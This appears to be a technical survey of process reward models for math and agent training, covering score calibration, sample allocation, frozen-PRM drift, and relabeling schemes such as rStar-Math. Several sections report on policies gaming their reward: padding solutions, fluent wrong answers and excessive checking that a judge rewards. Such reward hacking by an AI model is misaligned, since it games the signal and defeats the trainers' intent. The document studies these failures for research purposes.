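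Simpler methods fit one curve that converts each raw score into a corrected one. Three of these methods (temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning) often helped with a weak policy like Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores are nearly all too high, but typically failed on AIME24-25. A single curve gives a 0.95 on a competition problem the same correction as a 0.95 on an easy one, whereas a fine-tuned PRM can also use the text of the problem and the position of the step.

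A reward model can have a low ECE after calibration without being able to tell prefixes apart. One that gave every prefix the policy's average success rate would have an ECE of zero. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME24-25 problems, so predicting almost zero for every prefix is enough to reach the ECE of 0.004 measured for that policy.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and success rate, is harder to lower just by matching averages. Calibration reduced it from 0.414 to 0.069 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME24-25, but that is still a root-mean-square error of 0.26. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, the root-mean-square error after calibration is 0.29. Some of this error is noise from using only eight rollouts, but individual scores can clearly be far off even when the averages match.

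### What an inflated score costs

Calibration matters most when the scores decide how much compute to spend. If each sample is right with probability $p$, the number of samples needed for a 99% chance of at least one right answer is

$$N = \frac{\log(0.01)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. A score of 0.9 calls for 2 samples. If the true rate is 0.3, two samples include a right answer only 51% of the time, and the policy needs 13. At a true rate of 0.05 it needs 90.

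*Know What You Don't Know* applied this formula to best-of-N, capped at 64 samples. The PRM scored the problem alone, the formula set the number of samples from that score, and the original PRM then picked a solution. The calibrated runs used the cautious 10% quantile as $p$. The next table gives accuracy on MATH500, with the share of the 64-sample budget used in parentheses.

| PRM | Policy | Always 64 samples | Uncalibrated allocation | Calibrated allocation |
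|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.476 | 0.228 (1.6%) | 0.462 (64%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 | 0.467 (1.6%) | 0.622 (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.854 | 0.799 (1.6%) | 0.837 (23%) |
| Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.380 | 0.321 (8.5%) | 0.363 (64%) |
| Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.562 | 0.542 (8.5%) | 0.545 (25%) |
| Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.846 | 0.844 (8.5%) | 0.835 (10%) |

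A budget of 1.6% is about one sample per problem. The uncalibrated Qwen PRM gave nearly every problem a score of at least 0.99 before any solution steps were written, perhaps because a problem without steps contains no mistakes. Best-of-N then had only about one sample to choose from, so its accuracy was the same as for a single sample. The budget was identical for all six policies because the PRM's input was identical. After calibration, Llama-3.2-1B got about 41 samples per problem and Qwen-2.5-7B about 15.

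The paper's appendix results for Math-Shepherd's PRM are less favorable to calibration. Its raw scores for bare problems were lower, so the uncalibrated allocation already drew five or six samples, enough to get most of the benefit. Calibration helped Llama-3.2-1B by about 4 points. For Llama-3.1-8B it tripled the number of samples with almost no gain, and for Qwen-2.5-7B the uncalibrated allocation used fewer samples and was slightly more accurate.

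On AIME24-25, calibrating the Qwen PRM saved at most 9% of samples, which is reasonable because most of these problems would need more than 64 samples anyway.

The same formula can set the width of a beam search at each stage. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, one version scored 84.6% using a third as many generations as the full search, which scored 82.8%. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each, so the higher accuracy may be due to chance.

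### Predicting the whole range of success rates

A model trained to predict three fixed quantiles needs retraining to predict another, such as the 5% quantile. Because its output layer predicts each level separately, its 50% quantile can also come out above its 90% quantile. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. On a number line, the most efficient way keeps all points in order, so the resulting map never decreases, and it can supply the quantile at any level. Ma and colleagues train a network that takes the PRM's internal activations for the prefix as input and whose structure enforces this order.

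Using the whole predicted distribution of success rates, not just its average, changes how many samples a problem gets. Suppose the target is a 90% chance of at least one right answer. If the success rate is known to be 0.5, four samples are enough. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the problem needs 16 samples because the rate may be 0.1. Ma and colleagues average the chance of at least one right answer over the whole distribution, so problems with uncertain success rates get more samples.

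With the Qwen PRM, optimal transport lowered the ECE on AIME24-25 by 52% on average, compared with 25% for quantile regression. On MATH500 the reductions were 70% and 47%, but both figures include problems used in training. The comparison also favors the new method, because the quantile regression tested was a single linear layer on stored activations, without the adapters that *Know What You Don't Know* used to adjust the PRM itself. Comparing error figures across the two papers doesn't show which method is better, because even their uncalibrated ECEs for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME24-25 differ (0.508 in one and 0.770 in the other).

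Math-Shepherd's PRM was again harder to calibrate. Optimal transport lowered its average ECE by only 9% on MATH500 and raised it by 48% on AIME24-25. For R1-Llama-8B, the error rose from 0.220 to 0.544. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated scores inherit the PRM's ranking quality and that the method is sensitive to a shift between training and test problems. *Know What You Don't Know* reports much better results for the same PRM, with average errors near zero on both benchmarks. Its fine-tuning changed the activations as well as the output, which may be necessary for a weak PRM. Nobody seems to have tested the two methods under the same conditions.

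### Confidence estimates without new rollouts

Other 2026 work tries to make the scores more trustworthy without any data from the policy in use. BetaPRM, the model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, addresses noise in the labels. Ordinary training treats 12 successes in 16 rollouts as exactly 0.75, although a repeat might give 10 or 14. BetaPRM instead predicts a Beta distribution over the success rate, with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, and training maximizes the probability of the observed count. The standard deviation of the prediction is

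$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, the standard deviation is 0.20 if $\kappa = 4$ and 0.05 if $\kappa = 99$. A search can then distinguish an estimate of 0.7 that has low uncertainty from one that has high uncertainty.

The researchers tested BetaPRM on problems with images, using solutions by InternVL2.5-8B. In best-of-16 selection with a penalty for uncertain steps, it beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. They also used the estimates in a method that draws a small batch of solutions and stops sampling once the best solution's pessimistic score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Until then, it goes back to a weak or uncertain step in a competing solution and continues from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and slightly raised accuracy.

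However, a large $\kappa$ indicates confidence about the model that completed the rollouts. With more data from an old policy, BetaPRM could assign high confidence to a success rate that the new policy doesn't share. Qiao and colleagues compared BetaPRM with an ordinary PRM on four image benchmarks, using InternVL3-8B as the policy. BetaPRM selected slightly better solutions (55.7% compared with 55.0%), but its ECE was worse (0.286 compared with 0.257).

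BayesianPRM is meant to handle a change of policy by making the scores more conservative. It attaches several scoring heads to one network and learns how much weight to give each head for a given prefix. It then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by $\exp(-r/\beta_2)$, where $r$ is the head's score and $\beta_2$ controls the strength of the shift. For example, three heads with equal learned weights and scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have an average of 0.70. With $\beta_2 = 0.2$, the weighted average drops to about 0.58.

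BayesianPRM lowered the average ECE to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy to 56.5%. Without the downward shift, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points on each benchmark. But the size of the shift depends on how much the heads disagree, not on the policy. If all heads give 0.7, the score stays at 0.7 however weak the policy is. For a policy stronger than the one that made the labels, the shift goes in the wrong direction.

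### Rankings and votes

Calibration does little for a PRM that ranks a policy's solutions badly. Any correction that preserves the order of the solutions' scores leaves best-of-N with exactly the same choice. (Correcting each step separately and then averaging can change a few choices, and so can fine-tuning.)

Weighted voting is different, because shifting all the scores by the same amount can change the winner. Suppose four solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.3 each, while one gives 15 and scores 0.9. Adding the scores gives 1.2 for 12 and 0.9 for 15, so 12 wins. Subtracting 0.5 from every score first changes the totals to −0.8 and +0.4, so 15 wins. The five scores are still in the same order, but the low ones are now negative, so each one lowers the total for its answer.

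Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weight for a solution with score $r$:

$$w = \log\frac{\Pr(r \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(r \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the policy's chance of solving the problem and $m$ is the number of different answers in the sample. If $m = 5$ and a score is twice as common among wrong solutions as among right ones, the weight is −0.69 + 0.54 = −0.15 for a policy with $q = 0.3$ and −0.69 + 1.79 = 1.10 for one with $q = 0.6$. The same score therefore counts against an answer from the weaker policy but in favor of an answer from the stronger one. The derivation assumes independent samples and equally likely wrong answers, which is optimistic because policies tend to repeat the same mistakes.

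In practice, Kuang and colleagues got the best results by fitting a single number, the score $b$ at which the weight changes sign:

$$w = \log\frac{r}{1-r} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The search for $b$ tries many values on problems with known answers. It requires complete solutions but no rollouts from prefixes, and for MATH500 it used only 100 problems. The best $b$ was different for each policy, even with the same PRM.

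On MATH500, the calibrated vote beat ordinary score-weighted voting on average across 35 pairings of five policies and seven PRMs, using about 21% of the compute. The gain differed greatly between policies. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 32 samples on problems from the MATH training set, calibration raised accuracy from 59.9% to 65.1% for one DeepSeek policy and from 56.8% to 62.9% for another. For the Mistral policy and the two Qwen policies, it added less than a point. With a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, even the calibrated vote was on average only half a point better than majority voting.

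One value of $b$ per pairing is also a compromise, because the best weights vary a lot between problems. With the Qwen PRM, weights computed from each problem's true answer would have raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.5%. Kuang and colleagues tried to predict such weights for new problems, but their model didn't generalize.

### When the policy changes

A calibration made for today's policy goes out of date as training changes that policy. If the calibrated score for some problem is 0.3 and the policy's success rate rises to 0.6, the formula will still give 13 samples when 6 would be enough. This wastes compute but doesn't reduce accuracy. The error is worse in the other direction, because if the score is 0.6 and the policy's success rate on that kind of problem has fallen to 0.3, 6 samples will include a right answer 88% of the time instead of 99%. In a vote, an outdated threshold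 can cause solutions to count against their answer even though most of the new policy's solutions with the same scores are right.

The theoretical guarantee in *Know What You Don't Know* doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

Some calibrations take far fewer samples to renew than others. Best-of-N allocation uses only the score of the bare problem, so eight fresh solutions to each of 500 problems would give new success rates, using 4,000 samples instead of about 640,000. A voting threshold also requires only complete solutions with checked answers. Search requires calibrated scores for every prefix, so the rollouts have to be repeated. With that much sampling, it may make more sense to retrain the whole PRM on the new rollouts.

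## Training a policy against a frozen process reward model

RL changes the policy at every update, but most training runs freeze the PRM, keeping its weights fixed throughout, because new labels would require new rollouts. Setlur and colleagues' frozen process advantage verifiers (PAVs) stayed useful for thousands of iterations. In several other studies, the policy's answers got worse while its process scores rose.

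### How a policy moves away from its PRM

The drift happens in a loop:

1. The policy writes solutions, and the frozen PRM scores their steps.
2. The update makes high-scoring steps more likely, whether they deserve their scores or the PRM overrates them.
3. These steps become more common in the policy's solutions, so more of its later steps follow them.
4. The PRM's training data contains few or no prefixes like these, so its scores there depend on generalization. Some are too high and some too low.
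5. The next update favors the steps whose scores are too high. No new labels arrive to correct the scores, and the loop repeats.

The change can be fast. Suppose one solution in 200 contains a habit that the PRM overrates, and each update raises the odds of the habit by 10%. After 50 updates, 37% of solutions contain it, and after 100 updates, 99% do. If the PRM was trained on 5,000 solutions from the initial policy, only about 25 of them contained the habit.

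RL researchers saw this effect in video games before anyone trained PRMs on rollouts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with an Atari experiment from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In the Atari work, a reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and an agent trained on the rewards it predicted. Normally, the reward model kept learning from new clips as the agent improved. For this experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

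The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than one trained alongside its reward model, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score fell sharply. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind when the reward model kept learning.

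In most of their experiments, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons. These labels don't depend on how well the agent plays, so they can't go out of date the way rollout labels do. The more likely cause is that the new agent reached situations that weren't in the earlier agent's clips. Leike and colleagues call this distributional shift and recommend collecting feedback throughout training.

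### Failures with language models

The fastest failures occurred when the PRM's scores were the only reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way with three different PRMs. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 steps. With two of the PRMs, accuracy fell from about 53% to 2.2% and 0%. With the third, it rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20 and then fell to 0% around step 40.

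In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process scores alone, and its responses shortened until they were meaningless strings. They propose an explanation that doesn't require the PRM to be wrong. Each part of a solution gets credit equal to its score minus a fixed average, which they set at 0.5. Low scores early in a solution therefore reduce the probability of everything that leads to a good later step. For example, if the first ten tokens score 0.3 each and a later one scores 1.0, the early tokens contribute −2.0 and the later one +0.5, so the whole sequence becomes less likely.

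On a hard problem, even exact, current success rates could follow this pattern, staying low until the solution is nearly finished. Ding and colleagues therefore warn that even perfectly estimated process rewards are unsafe when used alone in this way. Their explanation is a hypothesis supported by one observed collapse, but if it is right, fresh labels would not have helped. To fix the problem, they keep the PRM frozen and add the outcome reward, minus its group average, to every token's credit. On MATH, this raised a 1.5B model's accuracy to 64.4%, compared with 61.2% for outcome-only GRPO.

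A different failure is the fluent wrong answer. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the policy has to find the largest possible value of

$$\frac{ab+bc+cd}{a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2}$$

when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are all positive. The policy assumes that the four numbers are equal and answers 3/4, although the maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. The argument is orderly and uses plausible inequalities, and the frozen PRM gives it 0.736. Other wrong solutions to the same problem average 0.643. If training simply adds such scores to the outcome reward, it rewards wrong solutions for being well written.

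*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using only the product of step scores from a frozen process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, as the reward. The policy scored 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% after outcome-only training. Among wrong solutions, those the PRM scored highly tended to be longer and have more steps than those it scored low. A 7B policy lost less than a point on the same benchmark, but its training updated only small adapters, which may have limited how much the policy could change.

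In these cases, other models had produced the PRM's training data. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) instead trained a PRM on rollouts from the policy it would later reward, a multi-turn agent. With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the process reward on validation data kept increasing while the success rate peaked and then declined. A PRM that starts on-policy can therefore still become unreliable during the run. But in the paper's main experiment, the success rate rose and then leveled off over 400 training steps, so the decline isn't inevitable.

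### A judge that rewarded checking

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B as an agent to edit movie trailers. It had to choose shots, put them in order, trim them, or finish the sound and transitions (which they call Fine Cut). Training ran for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films. The final test used 81 tasks from six other films, with four attempts at each.

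The process scores came from a judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rather than from rollout labels. The judge rated every turn three times, and training used the average. The grades for finished edits came partly from a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and partly from automatic comparisons with the real trailers. One run kept the weight on the process term at 0.5. Another held it at 0.5 until update 20, then lowered it to zero by update 30, leaving only the outcome reward.

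| Training | Content Selection | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Process weight fixed | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process weight decayed | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

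In the fixed-weight run, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more frames, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, all of which the judge rewarded, but it often ran out of its allowance before submitting an edit. With the decaying weight, the agent kept much of the extra inspection and finished far more often.

Because the judge's labels were never estimates of any policy's success rate, the agent's improvement couldn't make them obsolete. The judge may have scored checking too highly from the first update, but this would have done little harm until the agent checked so often that it ran out of turns.

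### Staleness or a flaw from the start

A late decline in accuracy doesn't prove that a PRM went out of date, because RL takes time to exploit even a flaw that was there from the beginning. The way to distinguish the two is to measure the PRM's error at several checkpoints. At each checkpoint $k$, the current policy $\pi_k$ writes new solutions and then completes a sample of their prefixes several times. The average error is

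$$e_k = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim d_{\pi_k}}\left[r_\theta(c) - V^{\pi_k}(c)\right]$$

where $d_{\pi_k}$ is the distribution of prefixes that $\pi_k$ writes. If the error is the same at every checkpoint, the PRM was flawed from the start. If it grows, the PRM is losing its fit to the policy, which is staleness.

For a PRM that predicts success rates, the average error doesn't even require rollouts. Every solution passes through one prefix at step $t$, so the average success rate of those prefixes is simply the policy's accuracy $J(\pi_k)$:

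$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[r_\theta(c_t)\right] - J(\pi_k) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[r_\theta(c_t) - V^{\pi_k}(c_t)\right]$$

If a solution ends before step $t$, its full text serves as the prefix. Rollouts are still needed to find out which prefixes the PRM overrates and whether it ranks them correctly.

The PRM's average error can also grow because the policy triggers an old flaw more often. If the PRM has always overrated restatements of the question by 0.4, and the share of prefixes that end in one rises from 2% to 60%, the average error rises from 0.008 to 0.24. The PRM is now less accurate on the policy's output, but its error on each restatement hasn't changed. Comparing its error on the same kind of step at every checkpoint reveals this.

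If the starting policy also completes the new prefixes, the split that Qiao and colleagues use can separate the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text from the change in the policy's own success rates.

#### What the studies measured

For most of the failures above, the cause is inferred from two curves, one of process scores and one of outcomes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* comes closest to measuring a growing error. Its PRM predicts future success, so if process reward and success rate are on the same scale, the widening gap between them is a growing average error. The gap doesn't show whether the error grew because the policy's prefixes changed or because its success rates from those prefixes changed.

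Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of freezing more directly by comparing frozen reward models with ones that kept learning. The PRIME paper makes a similar comparison for language models, using a method that updates a PRM during RL. Agrawal and colleagues checked their trained policies by scoring them with a second PRM. The policy trained on the Qwen PRM's scores alone averaged 0.508 under that PRM and 0.033 under Math-Shepherd's. The policy trained with their own method averaged 0.201 and 0.142, respectively, although both policies gave right answers less than 2% of the time. The first policy had clearly adapted to the particular PRM it was trained on, but a single comparison after training can't show when the error arose.

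Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, checked a process reward repeatedly during training, but the reward wasn't frozen. They ran new rollouts for every batch, so the labels always described the current policy. Each step's reward was its advantage, multiplied by a chosen weight and added to the outcome reward. With a weight of 5, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended 12.4 points lower than it did when trained on the outcome reward alone.

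Every four iterations, Singh and colleagues compared the part of the update that only step-level rewards can supply with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The cosine between the two stayed between 0.969 and 1.000, where 1 means the same direction, while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's choices became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting policy (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) was about 30 times as large as in runs that gave the process reward a low weight. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reward wasn't pointing the wrong way and that over-optimization fits the evidence better. A heavily weighted process reward can therefore greatly reduce a policy's accuracy even when the reward's labels are new.

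#### A monitoring table

The invented values below describe one training run against a frozen PRM that predicts success rates. The process score is the PRM's average score after the third step. For the last column, the current policy at each checkpoint completes the same set of prefixes that the starting policy generated.

| Update | Process score | Outcome accuracy | Tokens per solution | PRM error on new prefixes | PRM error on the first prefixes |
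|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 310 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 330 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 390 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 520 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 700 | +0.38 | +0.05 |

For the first 100 updates, the error on new prefixes is constant, so the PRM's scores are slightly too high but the PRM is not yet stale. At update 200 the error has grown but accuracy is still rising, which makes this the best point to intervene. With 2,000 solutions per checkpoint, the standard error of each average is about 0.01, so a rise from 0.07 to 0.11 is probably real.

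The last column stays close to zero throughout, so the PRM still scores the old prefixes reasonably well, even for the changed policy. The problem is therefore in what the policy now writes. Its outputs are getting longer, so it makes sense to look first for padding or repeated checks.

### Measures that leave the PRM frozen

#### A penalty for moving away from the start

The usual precaution is to subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting policy. With a weight $\beta$ on the penalty, the best policy for a single step has a simple form, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* uses to show why overrated steps are dangerous:

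$$\pi^*(s \mid c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(s \mid c)\,\exp\left(r_\theta(c,s)/\beta\right)}{Z(c)}$$

Here $r_\theta(c,s)$ is the PRM's score for taking step $s$ from prefix $c$, and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy writes a sound step 99% of the time and a flawed one 1% of the time, and the PRM scores the sound step 0.7 and the flawed one 0.9. The best policy then writes the flawed step 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, 36% with $\beta = 0.05$, and over 99% with $\beta = 0.02$.

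The penalty keeps the policy closer to text that resembles the PRM's training data, if that data came from a similar policy. But it also limits improvement, because it holds back a rare good step exactly as much as an equally rare bad one, and it doesn't change how the PRM ranks steps. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when every sample for a problem fails, outcome-only GRPO provides no learning signal, and the penalty just pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

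Several of the runs above used little or no penalty. Agrawal and colleagues set its weight to zero, Singh and colleagues left it out, and Ding and colleagues list a weight of 0.001. These runs' failures are therefore weak evidence about what a strong penalty would have prevented.

#### Decaying the process weight

In the trailer-editing study, reducing the process weight to zero stopped the policy from optimizing for the judge's approval during the rest of training and preserved what it had already learned from the process reward. The gain over outcome-only training came mostly from Fine Cut, the longest task. On the three shorter tasks, the two methods were nearly equal, averaging 0.568 and 0.559.

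The drawback is that later updates get no step-level guidance, even on problems where it would still help. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval from update 20 to update 30 after seeing the curves from their fixed-weight run, so finding the interval for a new task would probably require a trial run or regular monitoring. The method also requires an outcome reward good enough to train the policy on its own.

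#### Centering the scores of wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' method, PROGRS, takes the average process score of the wrong solutions to each problem and subtracts it from each wrong solution's score. Right solutions keep their full scores. The fluent answer of 3/4 then gets a bonus of 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093 instead of 0.736. The bonuses for wrong solutions to a problem therefore average zero, however high the PRM scores them.

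This discards the PRM's estimate of how good the wrong solutions are overall and keeps only their ranking. If the PRM ranks fluent errors higher, training reinforces them. The 3/4 solution still receives a higher reward than the average wrong one, and when every sample is wrong, the policy learns only from the ranking.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe the subtraction as a way to reduce noise without changing the expected gradient. That is roughly true for problems the policy almost never solves. On other problems, the subtraction also makes the reward favor correct solutions more strongly. If correct solutions average 0.80, the process bonus favors them by 0.16 before the subtraction and by 0.80 after it. Part of the benefit may come from this stronger outcome signal, which doesn't require a PRM.

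Averaged over ten seeds, PROGRS trained a 1.5B Qwen math model to 74.9% accuracy on MATH-500 with eight samples per problem, while outcome-only training reached 69.7% with sixteen. On AIME 2024, PROGRS was equally accurate without centering.

#### Using the PRM only when outcomes are silent

VeriGate uses the PRM to supply the reward only when all the samples for a problem are wrong and the outcome reward therefore can't separate them. Each step then gets the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps in the solution, normalized over all the samples for that problem. If some samples are right and some wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. If all are right, the PRM isn't used because there is nothing to fix.

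| Reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of PRM scores, always | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all samples are wrong | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, always | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

The restriction accounts for most of the difference. Even the crude product of scores works when the restriction is applied, while VeriGate's more careful step rewards do worse without it than outcome-only training. The gain over the best outcome-only methods is less certain, since Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, reached 44.4% on MATH-500 without any PRM.

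The rule prevents the PRM from overriding a useful outcome signal, but it also removes step-level credit on every problem with mixed results. The PRM's scores still determine the training signal on the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found them least related to correctness. These problems can make up most of the training set. Before training, all of the 1.5B model's samples failed on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems from the harder DAPO-MATH set. After an epoch of GRPO, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

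Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every summed reward for a problem leaves the policy update unchanged, which rules out one kind of reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover padding a solution with extra steps, which can raise the summed reward just as it raises a sum of values. Summing advantages instead would remove the incentive to pad.

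## Relabeling with new rollouts and new errors

None of the measures that leave the PRM frozen give it any information about the steps the policy has only recently started to write. The direct remedy is to collect solutions from the current policy, label their steps with new rollouts and retrain the PRM on them. One refresh runs like this:

1. Pause RL and save the current policy. If its accuracy has already started to fall, go back to the best checkpoint and continue from there later.
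2. Have the saved policy write several solutions to each of a set of problems with known answers.
3. Choose which solutions and prefixes to label.
4. Let a completer continue each prefix several times, and compute the labels from the checked answers as before.
5. Retrain the PRM, with or without the old data.
6. Compare the old and new PRMs on solutions kept out of training. Resume RL with the new one only if it does better.

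When to refresh depends on how fast the PRM's error on new prefixes grows, so a fixed schedule is only a rough guide. A warning sign that doesn't require measuring success would help. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* describes a reward-hacking run in which the success rate fell from 82% to 70%. The paper also tested several reward models trained on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose during training, so they could not serve as a warning. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a program can check answers throughout the run.

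Solutions from a checkpoint that has started to exploit the PRM are a poor basis for further training, but they are worth labeling because they contain the steps that the old PRM overrates. Problems on which every solution fails are also worth labeling, even though their labels are mostly zeros. The outcome reward can't separate the solutions to these problems, so the PRM's scores matter most there.

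The choice of completer also affects whether old labels stay usable. If the policy completes its own rollouts, its old labels describe a weaker model. Suppose a prefix had a success rate of 0.3 before the last round of training and has 0.6 now. A PRM trained on equal amounts of old and new data will learn to predict 0.45, which is wrong for both versions of the policy. With a fixed completer, the old labels remain comparable with the new ones, and a refresh only has to add new prefixes. If the old data is thrown out, the PRM may forget how to recognize errors that the policy could make again. A compromise is to keep some old prefixes and relabel them.

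The last choice is whether to continue training the old PRM or start again from a language model. Continuing takes less compute but may preserve old mistakes.

### What a refresh costs

With 1,000 problems, 4 solutions per problem, 10 steps per solution and 8 rollouts per step, one refresh requires

$$1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10 \times 8 = 320{,}000 \text{ completions.}$$

The last step doesn't need rollouts because the solution's final answer is already known, so the actual number of rollouts is 288,000. If each step has 30 tokens, the rollouts total about 43 million tokens, 36 times as many as the solutions.

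Relabeling takes far more tokens for long reasoning traces, because they have more steps to label and each completion is longer. If each solution has 100 steps of 100 tokens, the same refresh takes about 16 billion tokens. These solutions are 33 times as long as before, but labeling them takes about 370 times as many tokens.

There are several ways to economize:

- **Fewer rollouts per prefix.** With soft labels, one rollout per prefix gives the PRM the same target on average as eight. The labels are noisier, but 40,000 completions then cover all the prefixes. With hard labels, using fewer rollouts would change the target.
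- **Fewer prefixes per solution.** Labeling two randomly chosen prefixes from each solution takes 64,000 completions with eight rollouts each.
- **A binary search for the first error.** This checks at most four of the ten prefixes, for 128,000 completions. It assumes that the completer always fails after an error, so it works badly with a completer that often repairs mistakes.

### Four rounds of rStar-Math

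*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) alternated policy and reward training for four rounds on 747,000 math problems. It labeled steps by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of partial solutions to each problem. On every pass, the search follows promising steps down the tree, adds new ones and continues to a final answer. Each step on the path gains a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. Each pass therefore helps label every step on its path, without separate rollouts for each prefix. The policy also wrote Python code for every step, and the search discarded steps whose code failed to run.

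Guan and colleagues considered these totals too imprecise to use as scores. Instead, they used them to pick two good and two bad next steps from the same prefix, and trained a process preference model (PPM) to score the good ones higher. Pairs of good and bad steps may go out of date more slowly than success rates. When a policy improves, its success rate may rise after both steps in a pair, but it will often still be higher after the better step.

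Each round fine-tuned the policy, initially Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the best solutions from the search and trained a new PPM. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on MATH. "With PPM" means the PPM guided a search for eight solutions and chose one of them.

| Round | Data written by | Passes per problem | Problems solved | New policy alone | Round-1 policy with new PPM | New policy with new PPM |
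|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (236B) | 8 | 60.2% | 69.6 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 2 | Round-1 policy | 16 | 66.6% | 73.6 | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| 3 | Round-2 policy, guided by round-2 PPM | 16 | 77.9% | 75.8 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| 4 | Round-3 policy, guided by round-3 PPM | 16, more if unsolved | 90.3% | 78.4 | 87.0 | 89.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward model (PPM). The full system gained 14.2 points between rounds 1 and 4, and replacing the PPM while keeping the round-1 policy accounts for 11.8 of them.

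But fresher labels can't explain the gains after round 2. The round-2 PPM was on-policy for the round-1 policy because it learned from that policy's own search. The later PPMs learned from other policies' data, yet the round-1 policy did better with them. If a close match between policy and labels mattered most, it should have done best with the round-2 PPM. The difference was larger on AIME 2024, where the same policy solved 8 of the 30 problems with the round-2 PPM and 13 with the round-4 PPM.

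Several other things had improved in the meantime. From round 3 on, the PPM guided the search, which then found better solutions to harder problems. In round 4, problems unsolved after 16 rollouts got 64 more, and up to 128 if necessary. The share of Olympiad-level problems with a correct solution rose from 56.0% in round 2 to 80.6% in round 4. Each PPM also started from a fine-tuned policy, so later PPMs probably had a better base model.

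The largest jump, from round 1 to round 2, is harder to interpret. The labels in round 2 came from the policy itself instead of a much larger model, which might have helped. But the number of passes also doubled, and Guan and colleagues blame the first PPM's weakness on too few passes.

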